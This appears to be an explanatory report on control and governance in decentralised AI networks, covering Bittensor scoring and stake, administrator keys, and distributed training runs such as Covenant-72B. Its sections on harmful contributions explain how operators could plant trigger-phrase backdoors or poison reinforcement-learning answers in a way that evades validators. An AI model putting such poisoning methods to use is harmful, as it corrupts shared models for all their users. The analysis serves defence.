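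Concentration can also change suddenly, because an operator that fails the capacity test loses its votes. *Three fixes, three new attacks*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, describes the danger for any network that measures thresholds against the power currently present. If an attacker with 20 of 100 units knocks honest operators with 60 units offline, it then has half of the remaining 40. The post recommends a floor that keeps the total used in the calculation from falling below a fixed fraction of its normal level. Gonka's published quorum formula uses current voting power and has no such floor.

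Something similar happened to Gonka in May 2026, when an attacker sent unusually formed requests that disrupted machines running Kimi. Many operators dropped out for an epoch, and the network's active weight fell sharply. A vote on a major upgrade was open at the time and did not pass, but Gonka does not connect the two events, and the attacker's purpose is unknown. Under the October rule, operators who drop out return with no votes and have to wait another epoch to regain them. This slows down attackers who rent machines, but it would also lengthen the time that victims of an attack like the one in May cannot vote.

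## Control through scoring, stake and administrator keys

In the Bittensor network, miners compete for newly created tokens, and validators' scores determine their pay. Unlike Gonka's operators, miners get no votes for their hardware. Anyone who wants miners to run a different model has to change what earns a high score. Whoever holds the network's administrator keys can change how scores are converted into pay.

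### Subnets and the people in them

Bittensor is divided into separate markets called subnets, each for one kind of work, such as answering prompts, translating text or storing data. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, describe four roles:

- The subnet owner sets the task and writes the rules by which validators test and score miners.
- Miners do the work.
- Validators send tasks to miners and score the results.
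- Delegators lend their stake to a validator and receive part of its earnings.

A subnet's owner does not have to run it. Astrid Intelligence, a listed company, keeps the owner key of subnet 127 while another firm, Zils, operates the subnet, according to the company's *Subnet 127 update*.

The network's main token is TAO, and each subnet also has a token of its own, known as alpha. A validator's influence in a subnet depends on its stake weight, for which Bittensor's *Implementation of the Yuma Consensus Epoch* gives this formula:

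stake weight = alpha staked in the subnet + 0.18 × TAO staked on the root network

The root network is a general staking pool that belongs to no single subnet. A validator with 2,000 of a subnet's alpha tokens and 10,000 TAO on root has a stake weight of 3,800 in that subnet. A validator needs a stake weight of at least 1,000 to score miners, and by default only the 64 validators with the highest stake weight in a subnet may do so. Because root stake counts in many subnets at once, a large TAO holder can influence scoring in a subnet even if it owns little of that subnet's token. Nearly half of all TAO was on root in July 2026, according to Bittensor's *Releases*.

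For years, 18 per cent of each subnet's new tokens went to the owner, 41 per cent to miners, and 41 per cent to validators and their delegators. An upgrade in October 2026 let the owner change this split once a week. The owner may take at most 33 per cent, validators may get at most 50 per cent, and miners must get at least 33 per cent.

### How Yuma Consensus combines scores

Validators often disagree, partly because the quality of an AI model's answer is a matter of judgement and partly because some of them may favour their own miners. Bittensor combines their scores with a procedure called Yuma Consensus. Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the miners, and the software then does the following:

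1. For each miner, it finds the highest score that enough stake supports. A validator supports a score if it gave the miner that score or a higher one.
2. It cuts every higher score down to this limit, which is called clipping.
3. It multiplies each remaining score by the validator's share of the stake and adds up the results. A miner's share of the total is its share of the miners' pay.
4. It pays validators according to how much of each miner's support came from them.

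Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* gives the mathematics. If validator i holds a share S_i of the stake and gives miner j the score W_ij, then

C_j = the largest w for which validators with W_ij ≥ w hold at least a share κ of the stake

R_j = sum over all validators of S_i × min(W_ij, C_j)

miner j's share of pay = R_j / (sum of R over all miners)

The threshold κ is usually about one half.

#### An example with three validators and two miners

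The software discards any score a validator gives its own account, unless the validator is the subnet owner. But it cannot detect when two accounts have the same owner, so a validator could inflate the score of a miner it secretly owns.

| | Share of stake | Score for X | Score for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator A | 40% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Validator B | 35% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Validator C | 25% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
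| Limit after step 1 | | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Only A supports a score of 0.7 for X, and 40 per cent of the stake is too little. A and B together support 0.6. For Y, only C supports 0.9, but B and C together support 0.4 with 60 per cent of the stake. The software therefore lowers A's score for X to 0.6 and C's score for Y to 0.4:

R_X = 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.475

R_Y = 0.40 × 0.3 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.360

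X gets 56.9 per cent of the miners' pay and Y gets 43.1 per cent. Without clipping, Y would have received 48.5 per cent. If C had given the same scores as B, Y would have received only 37.5 per cent, so the manipulation still raised Y's share by 5.6 percentage points. Clipping lowers scores that are too high but doesn't raise C's unfairly low score for X.

C loses money as a validator, however. The software records a "bond" between each validator and each miner, which is the validator's share of the stake-weighted scores that the miner received. It changes bonds gradually, with 10 per cent of the new value and 90 per cent of the old one in each round. A validator's pay is the sum of its bonds, each multiplied by that miner's share of pay. If everyone keeps giving the same scores and the subnet applies the full penalty for excessive ones, C ends up with 15.0 per cent of the validators' pay.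 With B's scores it would have had 26.0 per cent. (Some subnets use a newer formula for bonds, which would give different figures.)

C therefore gives up 11.1 points of the validators' pay to gain 5.6 points of the miners' pay. C loses overall as long as the two pools are equal, as they were before October 2026. The new limits seem to allow an owner to make the miners' pool more than about twice the size of the validators' pool, which would make the same manipulation profitable.

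#### When the majority is dishonest

Now suppose C holds 55 per cent of the stake, A holds 25 and B holds 20, and all three give the same scores as before. C's stake alone is enough to set the limits, which become 0.1 for X and 0.9 for Y. Y receives 86.7 per cent of the miners' pay, and C receives 73.3 per cent of the validators' pay. A and B, which scored the miners honestly, get 13.3 per cent each.

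The procedure rewards agreement with the majority of stake because it has no separate measure of quality. Bittensor states that it assumes an honest majority. Even an honest majority can gradually lose its share of the stake if its members' scores differ too much, because varied scores make manipulation easier to hide. The developers simulated networks with 64 validators and 448 miners in which honest participants held 60 per cent of the stake. To keep that share, honest validators had to give honest miners 60 per cent of their total score when their scores did not vary, and 73 per cent with a typical variation of 40 per cent.

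A planned alternative, Null Consensus, would give a single validator even more control. Subnets that opt in would pay miners according to the scores of the validator with the most stake, and pay validators in proportion to stake. In the first example, A alone would decide that X gets 70 per cent and Y gets 30. CoinGape's *Grayscale Advances Plans to List Bittensor ETF on NYSE Arca* reported in October 2026 that Bittensor had released Null Consensus, but in mid-November Bittensor's own release list still described it as upcoming.

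### How concentrated the stake is

Protection against dishonest scores depends on how many independent parties it takes to reach half of the stake. Lui and Sun collected about 6.7 million daily records of 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets from 20 March 2023 to 12 February 2025. They calculated three measures for each subnet, including the Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone holds the same amount, to nearly 1, when one wallet holds everything. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared shares, so ten equal holders give 0.1 and a single holder gives 1.

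| Measure | Stake: median (range) | Rewards: median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the richest 1% of wallets | 90% (38% to nearly 100%) | 24% (12% to 57%) |
| Gini coefficient | 0.99 (0.73 to 0.998) | 0.93 (0.20 to 0.99) |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 0.089 (0.034 to nearly 1) | 0.049 (0.0003 to 0.63) |

In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets held 51 per cent of the stake. Stake tended to be less concentrated in older subnets and in those with more wallets.

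The percentages exaggerate the inequality somewhat. Most wallets belong to miners, who don't need a large stake to work, so a subnet would look unequal even if its validators all held the same amount. Some subnets in the study had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, but CoinGape gives a subnet's capacity as 256 participants, so the counts probably include many wallets that had already left. Small wallets affect the Herfindahl-Hirschman index less. Its median of 0.089 is about what eleven equal holders would produce. Six of those eleven would form a majority, which is still a small group even if every wallet has a different owner.

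Lui and Sun also measured the correlation between stake and rewards, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. It was about 0.80 to 0.95 for validators and 0.50 to 0.80 for miners. The correlation between miners' performance and their rewards was only 0.10 to 0.30. They conclude that the network rewards stake more than quality. However, they measured performance with a "trust" score, which reflects whether validators agree about a miner, so it's a weak guide to the quality of the miner's work.

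One proposed cap would ignore any stake above the 88th percentile of wallets. When the cap was applied to past data, a majority required about 20 per cent of wallets instead of 1 to 2 per cent. In practice, though, the cap would give large holders a reason to split their stake among several wallets, as would votes based on the square root of stake. The 64-validator limit would make splitting harder.

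Both researchers work for FLock.io, which works in the same field. Their data also end just before an upgrade on 13 February 2025 that changed how subnets attract stake and tokens. No comparable study seems to cover the period since then.

Later figures cover only individual investors. Fortune (2025) reported that in 2024 the investment firm Polychain held about $200 million in TAO, the Digital Currency Group (DCG) about $100 million and Dao5 $50 million. DCG's subsidiary Yuma, which shares its name with the scoring procedure, announced in September 2026 that it had more than $200 million staked on Bittensor, according to Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*. At October's price of about $250, that would equal some 800,000 TAO, or nearly 4 per cent of the 21 million that can ever exist. DCG is also the indirect parent of Grayscale, a company that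 wants to list a Bittensor fund on a stock exchange. Grayscale's own filing names DCG's large holdings as a risk, as TAO Daily's *Grayscale Files Amended S-1 for Bittensor Trust* reports. (TAO Daily is a news site about Bittensor.)

### The scoring rule as a means of control

Miners earn more by doing whatever raises their scores, so whoever writes the scoring rule decides what they work towards. The rule can determine which model miners run and how it behaves without naming any model. For example, a subnet owner who wants miners to run a larger model can add harder questions to the test, so that miners who keep a small model earn less. If the test gives low scores to refusals, miners have a reason to load a model that refuses fewer requests.

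Validators can resist a change to the scoring program because it runs on their machines and they can keep using the old version. A validator who does this alone risks the same loss of pay as C in the first example. Validators with about half of the stake would have to refuse the change together to block it. In practice, the largest validators decide whether the owner's rule takes effect.

A scoring rule may also reward behaviour that its authors did not want. The documented cases on Bittensor mostly involve validators and subnet teams:

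- Bittensor used to divide new TAO among subnets partly by how much money flowed into each subnet's token. Some teams bought their own tokens to increase the measured flow. A revised formula, live by May 2026, subtracted subsidies to close this loophole, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*.
- Validators can pass their influence to other accounts, known as child hotkeys. Some collected extra rewards by moving them between linked accounts without doing more validation. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Rolls Out Major Mainnet Upgrade* describes this as a "free lunch" that the upgrade set out to end.
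- A validator can copy other validators' scores instead of testing miners, because agreement with the majority pays. Lui and Sun suggest stronger rewards for validators' performance to discourage this. Subnets can also make validators submit their scores in hidden form and reveal them later. A copier then has only old scores to work from, although old scores may be good enough if miners' quality changes slowly.

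Documented cases of miners exploiting a rule are harder to find, but Bittensor's developers clearly expect such exploitation. In July 2026 they introduced a deposit for miners, and they had also announced penalties that would let owners punish bad work over longer periods.

The same kind of control exists between subnets. In June 2026, Bittensor replaced the flow formula with one based partly on the price of each subnet's token. TAO Daily's *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet* describes the new formula as defining "what the chain now optimizes for". *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) explains that a July version divided new TAO purely in proportion to average token prices. Another upgrade that month sharply reduced payments to subnets below a certain level of demand. Each change gave subnet teams a new target, and miners, validators and token holders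 did not vote on any of them.

### Three administrator keys

A group called the Triumvirate has the power to change these formulas. Bittensor's *Governance*, which describes the position in mid-2026, states that there was no voting on the ledger. Major changes went through an administrator account called sudo. The Opentensor Foundation, which long led the project, had three keys to this account, and any two were enough to make a change.

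Bittensor's *Senate*, last edited in September 2025, describes a body of up to twelve members, each holding more than 2 per cent of total stake, who could vote on the Triumvirate's proposals. The developers have since removed the senate from the software.

Blockworks' *Token Transparency*, a disclosure report from October 2026, confirms that the administrator account needs two of three signatures and that the software contains no voting system. The three key holders are employees of the Opentensor Foundation, which has not published their names. A second organisation, the Rao Foundation, develops the protocol and runs the nodes that add entries to the ledger. These nodes are separate from the validators that score miners. Even without an administrator key, the Rao Foundation could presumably delay or omit transactions, including stake transfers and scores.

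Bittensor's *Release process* explains how an upgrade takes effect:

1. The developers' system builds the new software in a way that lets anyone repeat the build and compare the digital fingerprints.
2. It installs the software on two test networks, with human approval before the second.
3. It submits the upgrade to the main network, where nothing happens until two members of the Triumvirate sign.
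4. After they sign, the new software replaces the old on the ledger.

Rao Foundation's *Runtime 439 (proposed)* describes an upgrade that is ready but still needs the Triumvirate's signatures. Requiring these signatures makes it hard for a single developer or a hacker to slip in a change. Outsiders can check exactly which code the Triumvirate approved, but they have no say in the approval.

The Triumvirate cannot alter the models on miners' computers, but two key holders can change who gets paid and for what. Because miners compete for pay, this also gives the key holders considerable control over the models.

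### The planned two-stage system

Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated in August 2026, describes a procedure that would add a vote after the Triumvirate's decision.

A proposal has to come from an approved group of up to 20 proposers. It fails unless two of the Triumvirate's three members vote for it within seven days. If it passes, two groups of 16 review it. The "economic" group consists of the accounts with the highest average stake over time among those registered on the root network. A new account has to wait about 30 days to qualify, so nobody can buy a seat immediately. The "building" group consists of the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices, excluding subnets younger than 180 days. Both groups change every 60 days. Anyone in both groups counts once, so there are at most 32 voters.

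The review begins with a 24-hour delay, which can grow to two days as votes against accumulate. If the percentages apply to all eligible voters, the possible results with a full electorate are:

| Votes | Result |
|---|---|
| At least 24 in favour (75%) | The proposal takes effect at once |
| At least 17 against (51%) | The proposal fails |
| Anything else | The proposal takes effect when the delay ends |

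On Gonka, a proposal fails if too few people vote, but here it would take effect even if 16 of the 32 voters opposed it and the other 16 ignored it. This prevents absent voters from blocking urgent repairs, but opponents would have to read the proposal, organise a majority and vote within two days. Bittensor listed eleven upgrades for July and August 2026. At that pace, the 32 voters would have to review a new one every five or six days.

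The reviewers could also block changes but not start them. Only members of the approved group could submit proposals, and replacing a member of that group or of the Triumvirate would require a proposal that the Triumvirate accepts, so the reviewers could not remove two Triumvirate members who wanted to stay. In a February 2026 draft, the Opentensor Foundation controlled most of the accounts that could make proposals, according to TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input*. Bittensor's later documents describe the proposers as about 20 members of the community. That spreads the right to propose more widely, but miners and ordinary token holders would still have no direct vote.

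Bittensor did not seem to have introduced the system by mid-November 2026, when the release list had no entry for it and the documented release process still required two Triumvirate signatures. The Block had reported that the system would arrive in the first half of the year, and in May Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves promised it for the summer. According to Blockworks, Steeves published a plan in June to decentralise the protocol fully by about December 2027.

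Even after its introduction, the review would have no effect until the two groups had members. If a group has fewer than 16 eligible candidates, its membership doesn't change, so at the start it would stay empty. The Triumvirate would then decide alone, as it does now.

### The Covenant AI dispute

In April 2026 Covenant AI, the team behind the Bittensor-trained model Covenant-72B, left the network after a public dispute with Steeves. Covenant accused him of keeping control over a network presented as decentralised, and Steeves denied it.

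Public records support part of the accusation. By mid-2026 at the latest, two signatures were enough to change any rule on the ledger, and nobody outside the Triumvirate could veto the change. The records do not show that Steeves held one of the keys. Blockworks reports that he led the Opentensor Foundation until he stepped down in February 2026, and that he now works on the protocol at the Rao Foundation. Someone in that position can greatly influence what the key holders sign, but a list of signatures would not reveal that influence.

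The ledger's records could settle whether anyone used the administrator account against Covenant's subnets, because they include the date and content of each such action. The ledger also records token sales, which matter because, under the formula Bittensor used that spring, money leaving a subnet's token could reduce the subnet's share of new TAO. A large holder could therefore put pressure on a subnet by selling, without any special power. The ledger shows which account sold and when, but not always who owned the account, and never why they sold. No independent party seems to have reconstructed what happened.

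On a community call that month, TAO Daily reports, Steeves in turn accused a subnet owner of walking away while continuing to receive 18 per cent of the subnet's new tokens. His account fits Covenant's departure. The payments could continue because the rules gave that share to whoever held the owner key, and nobody could transfer the key's rights to someone else. Anyone can check the payments on the ledger, but that doesn't establish that the owner was wrong to keep them, since the network's rules provided for them.

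His solution was to open subnet ownership to challenge. Under a system called conviction, people lock up a subnet's tokens for a set period and receive a score based on the amount and the time. The plan in May was to allow a takeover at 10 per cent conviction in subnets more than a year old. Bittensor opened ownership to challenge in July and changed the test in August, so that a single account has to reach 18 per cent. An owner who leaves can now lose the subnet, but an owner who stays can also lose it if a wealthier rival locks up enough tokens. The new owner also gains the right to write the scoring rule.

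## Training a shared model on operators' machines

Gonka's operators choose among models that outside developers trained. When a network trains its own model, the operators' machines also produce the weights, so an operator can influence how the model behaves for everyone who uses it, including people who run it elsewhere.

### Training with little communication

In ordinary training, many GPUs hold copies of the same model and work on different pieces of text. After every step, which is one small adjustment of the weights, they combine their results. This requires very fast connections. An adjustment to a model with 72 billion weights consists of 72 billion numbers, or 144 GB at 16 bits each, and takes about 19 minutes to send over a 1 Gbit/s connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this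 way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

Most projects avoid this with a method that goes back to DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. The nodes combine their results much less often:

1. Every node starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Node i trains alone for many steps on its own share of the text and ends with the weights θ_i.
3. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones and sends the difference, Δ_i.
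4. The network averages the differences from all N nodes and updates the shared model.

Δ_i = θ − θ_i

Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_N) / N

new θ = θ − α × Δ

α sets how much of the average change the network applies. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and three nodes end with 0.90, 0.94 and 0.86. The weight falls by 0.10 on average, so the new weight is 0.90 if α is 1, and 0.935 if α is 0.65. DiLoCo also adds momentum to the last formula, so that part of the earlier changes carries into the current round.

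Douillard and colleagues found that nodes could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. But the loss grows with the number of nodes. According to Epoch AI, going from one node to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, a network of 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much computation as centralised training to produce an equally good model.

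Nodes can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes SparseLoCo, a method in which a node sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers and rounds each to 2 bits. The node stores what it left out and adds 95 per cent of it to its next change, so small adjustments build up until they are large enough to send. For a model with 72 billion weights, each message is about 2 GB.

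The table shows the effect for a node that needs 40 seconds per step and sends at 1 Gbit/s.

| What the node sends | Training between exchanges | Sending | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full change after every step | 40 seconds | 19 minutes | 3% |
| Full change after 30 steps | 20 minutes | 19 minutes | 51% |
| Compressed change after 30 steps | 20 minutes | 16 seconds | 99% |

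Each node must also download the other nodes' changes. With 20 nodes, that is another 38 GB, or about five minutes at the same speed. Lidin and colleagues report that the whole exchange took only 70 seconds, with downloads limited to 500 Mbit/s per node. At that speed the downloads alone would take ten minutes, so probably either the real connections were faster or the limit applied to each of a node's eight GPUs.

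### Who took part in the main training runs

Covenant AI, Prime Intellect and Nous Research have run most of the well-known projects. The figures below come from the developers' reports, except the INTELLECT-2 node count, which comes from Epoch AI.

| Model | Work by outside operators | Admission | Participants | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | trained copies of the model | by approval | up to 14 nodes | 8 H100 GPUs per node |
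| INTELLECT-2 | generated practice answers | open | more than 800 nodes | mixed, including consumer GPUs |
| INTELLECT-3 | none | none | one company | 512 H200 GPUs in one cluster |
| Consilience 40B | trained copies of the model | by approval | no figure given | designed to fit on one GPU server |
| Covenant-72B | trained copies of the model | open | at least 70 over the whole run | at least 8 B200 GPUs per node |

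#### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI trained this model on a Bittensor subnet before it left the network in the dispute with Steeves. Anyone could join without approval, but eight B200s are data-centre equipment, so only companies and well-funded individuals could take part. The figure of 70 counts registrations on the ledger. Lidin and colleagues call it a lower bound because a registration can pass from one participant to another, but one participant can also hold several, so the number of participants could be below 70.

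On average, 24.4 nodes sent changes in each round, and the network used 16.9 of them. The maximum was 20. A validator selected the changes with a procedure called Gauntlet:

- It measures how well the model predicts a small sample of text before and after it applies a node's change. A larger improvement earns a higher score.
- It compares the improvement on text that the network assigned to the node with the improvement on other text. If the node did better on the other text, its score is negative, because it may have copied someone else's work.
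- It checks that each node is online and has the current version of the model.
- It keeps a ranking over many rounds, because a score from one small sample depends heavily on chance.

The nodes then downloaded the selected changes from Cloudflare storage and updated their own copies of the model. The run needed no central cluster, but it depended on one validator's choices and one storage provider.

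Covenant's researchers chose the model's design, which follows Meta's Llama 3, and set a target of about 1.1 trillion training tokens. Almost all the text came from DCLM, a public collection of web pages. For the last 14.2 billion tokens, they switched to a higher-quality mix of instructions, code, mathematics and web text.

Fewer operators took part than the researchers had planned for, so training needed more steps to process the same amount of text, and the researchers held the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) constant for 13,500 steps. When progress slowed near the end, they lowered α from 1 to 0.65. The paper describes these as the researchers' decisions and mentions no vote by the operators.

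Covenant then trained a chat version on another 14.8 billion tokens, outside the network and without the operators' involvement. This stage largely determines how a model responds to users.

Lidin and colleagues compared the model before chat training with five others, using the same test software. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of their seven tests. ARC-Challenge contains science questions, HellaSwag requires choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, WinoGrande requires working out what a pronoun refers to, and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects.

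| Model | Weights | Training tokens | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained over the internet* | | | | | | |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 44.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 | 32.7 |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 31.1 | 63.7 | 57.0 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 | 67.1 |
| *Trained in data centres* | | | | | | |
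| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 45.1 | 76.2 | 69.4 | 41.7 |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B is roughly level with the two large data-centre models, although it trained on less text than either. Its lead on MMLU seems to come from the final data mix, which raised its score from 62.5 to 67.1. It trailed both models before that. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the comparison shows that a network with open admission can match a data-centre model that is several years old.

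The chat version did worse than K2's chat version on school mathematics problems (63.9 per cent against 79.0) but better on a test of following instructions precisely (64.7 against 45.5).

#### The INTELLECT models

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo. Nodes trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates. The smaller Llama 2 7B scored higher on all seven tests, but had trained on twice as much text. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about as capable as a small Qwen model trained at about the same time with a similar amount of computation, which suggests that DiLoCo did little to reduce quality.

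INTELLECT-2 used reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a problem many times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. Outside operators generated the answers, and a trusted cluster used them to update the weights. The operators' nodes did about 4.5 times as much computation as the cluster. After each update, relay servers took 14 minutes on average to send the 62 GB of new weights to the nodes.

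Prime Intellect, not the operators, decided what the model learned. According to *INTELLECT-2*, the company started from an existing model, QwQ-32B, and selected 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming problems. It also rewarded the model for keeping its answers to a requested length. Anyone could register a machine as a node, but a central program invited nodes and gave them tasks. A node lost its stake and its place in the network if its answers failed the checks.

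Prime Intellect reported that INTELLECT-2 improved on QwQ-32B. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse, but consider it unclear whether decentralised training was the cause. The later tests raised doubts about reinforcement learning results in general.

As of June 2026, INTELLECT-3 is the latest INTELLECT model on Prime Intellect's blog. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company trained it for two months on a single cluster, starting from GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion weights by the Chinese company Z.ai. INTELLECT-3 scored higher than Z.ai's own finished version on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition (88.0 per cent against 82.0) and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (81.9 against 73.9). It scored lower than the larger DeepSeek-V3.2 on a test of graduate-level science (74.4 per cent against 81.4).

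These results show what Prime Intellect's training software can do, but they are not evidence for decentralised training. The company's return to a single cluster also shows that operators can influence a developer's training only while the developer needs their machines.

#### Psyche

Nous Research runs its training network, Psyche, through a smart contract on the Solana blockchain. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains that the contract keeps the list of participants, assigns training text at random and moves the training run from one phase to the next. Nodes join and leave between blocks of steps, for example every 500 steps. If too few remain, the run pauses, so operators can collectively stop it by leaving.

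Psyche's compression method, DisTrO, resembles the one behind JPEG images. Each node keeps a running average of its adjustments, breaks it down into slow and fast variations, and picks out the strongest components. It then sends only their positions and whether each is positive or negative. The network applies the combined result, Q, with a step size of η:

new w = w − η × Q

Nous Research presents Psyche as a way to create models that no single entity controls, but it made the main decisions about Consilience 40B, the model for Psyche's first large run. It chose the design and planned to train on 20 trillion tokens of web text and program code. It avoided specialised collections that mainly raise test scores because it wanted the model to represent human writing as broadly as possible. It also decided to release one version without a final training stage on high-quality data, because it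 thought that stage might make the model less creative.

Lidin and colleagues tested a version of the model that had trained on 6 per cent of the planned text. It scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, which is no better than guessing, since each question has four options. Because the model was only partly trained, this score is weak evidence of how well the method works.

### Distance from the largest models

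In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. These runs took between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, so it still used about 1,000 times less than the largest models.

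Decentralised runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest models. Epoch AI calculates that they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but it doubts that the networks can obtain enough chips. It makes two comparisons:

- A network with the peak computing power of Folding@home could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. This would be enough for a model on the scale of GPT-4. (Epoch AI's figure for that peak is more than twice the conservative estimate by Zimmerman and colleagues.)
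- Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion. AI hardware worth that much could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations, enough for one of the largest runs in 2025.

Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that there is "no core technical blocker" to training on volunteers' machines. Epoch AI largely agrees about the technology but expects decentralised training to stay behind centralised training for the rest of the decade. If so, operators will mainly influence openly available models that are less capable than the best ones.

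### Harmful contributions

A node may send a bad change because its hardware is faulty, or because its owner wants to ruin the model or give it a hidden behaviour. The damage depends partly on how the network combines the changes.

Suppose seven nodes send changes for one weight. Five honest ones send 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, and two attackers each send −2.00.

| Method | Combined change |
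|---|---|
| Average of the five honest nodes | 0.10 |
| Average of all seven | −0.50 |
| Average after reducing large values to the median size | 0.04 |
| Median | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean, without the two highest and two lowest values | 0.09 |

If the nodes' updates to a model weight are combined with a plain average, two attackers can push the weight as far as they like in the wrong direction. Using the median or the trimmed mean keeps the result close to the updates from honest nodes.

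The median stays within the range of the honest values as long as fewer than half of the contributions are bad. With five attackers and five honest nodes, the median would be −0.96. A trimmed mean that drops the b highest and b lowest values tolerates up to b bad contributions. With 20 nodes, dropping four values from each end protects against four attackers, or 20 per cent of the nodes, but also discards some honest work in every round.

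These limits keep out extreme values, but they don't guarantee a good model. They are also useful only under certain conditions:

- Honest nodes have to send similar changes. If two of the seven nodes train on a rare language and need to change the weight by 0.50, the median ignores them just as it ignores attackers. Assigning text at random reduces this problem.
- Attackers must control less than the tolerated share of accounts, however many people stand behind them. In an average Covenant round, a party with nine accounts would have had more than half of the contributions the network used. The hardware requirement made this expensive but not impossible.
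- Whoever selects and combines the changes has to be honest. In Covenant's case, a dishonest validator could have admitted only attackers.

A median also works badly with strong compression. If 20 nodes each send 64 of every 4,096 numbers, each weight receives a value from only 0.3 nodes on average. The median of all 20 would therefore be zero for almost every weight, and the model would hardly learn.

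Covenant instead averaged the changes after scaling each one relative to the median size. It measured size over a node's whole change, so the third method in the table is a simplified version. The scaling prevents any one node from dominating a round, but an attacker in a group of 20 still controls about 5 per cent of the total change.

#### Changes that pass the checks

A hidden behaviour, or backdoor, appears only when a request contains a particular trigger. For example, an operator could supplement its assigned text with documents in which a rare phrase always comes before insecure code. The model would learn to write insecure code after that phrase and behave normally otherwise.

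Gauntlet would have difficulty detecting this. The node does train on its assigned text, so its change improves the model's predictions, and the validator's small samples are unlikely to contain the phrase. Scaling doesn't help either, because the change is of normal size. Training by honest nodes would tend to reverse a change that makes ordinary predictions worse, but not one that affects only a rare phrase. Small changes of this kind could add up over Covenant's roughly 6,200 rounds.

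Lidin and colleagues designed Gauntlet to filter out copied, faulty and low-quality work. They don't report a trial in which someone tried to plant a backdoor, so how well it would resist such an attempt is unknown.

Psyche has a similar gap. Its developer, Nous Research, wants to give the same text to several nodes and compare the results, but results from honest nodes differ slightly because of rounding and compression. It therefore checks for similarity, combining three measures because an attacker might satisfy any one of them. As with checks of inference, an attacker could exploit the tolerance for honest differences to keep pushing the model in one direction. Nous Research calls a practical version of these checks "still an open problem" and says that only experiments can show how much influence an attacker would have.

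#### Poisoned reinforcement learning

In INTELLECT-2, operators supplied the answers that the trusted cluster used to calculate changes to the weights, but they could not send changes themselves. The cluster compared each answer's reward with the average reward for answers to the same problem. Suppose the model answers a problem 16 times and gets four right. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.25. In the simplest version of the method, a correct answer counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25.

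If an operator reports one wrong answer as correct, the average reward rises to 0.31 and that answer counts as +0.69, so training makes the wrong answer more likely. *INTELLECT-2* describes a check that reported rewards fall within fixed limits, but a false reward of 1 would pass it. Someone has to mark the answer again to catch the false report. This takes little computation for a mathematics problem with a known solution, but checking a programming answer means running its tests again, and in INTELLECT-2 the operators' own machines ran the programs.

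An operator could also influence the model without reporting anything false. The network assigns problems to each node, so the operator cannot pick easy ones, but it could generate 100 answers to a problem and submit only the 16 that recommend a certain company's software. All 16 come from the correct model, so a fingerprint of the activations would match. A shared random seed for picking tokens, as in Token-DiFR, would make this much harder because the operator could no longer generate extra answers and choose among them.

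Training kept collapsing, so Prime Intellect limited how much one token in a badly scored answer can change the model's weights, and reduced unusually large adjustments. These limits should also weaken the effect of a single poisoned answer, but they would do less against an operator that supplies many slightly biased ones.

### Weights that no participant holds in full

In Covenant-72B, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, every training node held the whole model. An operator that disagreed with the developers could leave, keep its copy and train it further. Covenant-72B's weights are also public, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, so people who never took part can train the model further too.

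Pluralis Research, another start-up, wants to train models so that no participant ever holds all the weights. Like split serving, its method gives each node only some of the layers. The last node in the chain compares the model's prediction with the actual text and calculates the error. Corrections then travel back through the chain, and each node uses them to adjust only its own layers.

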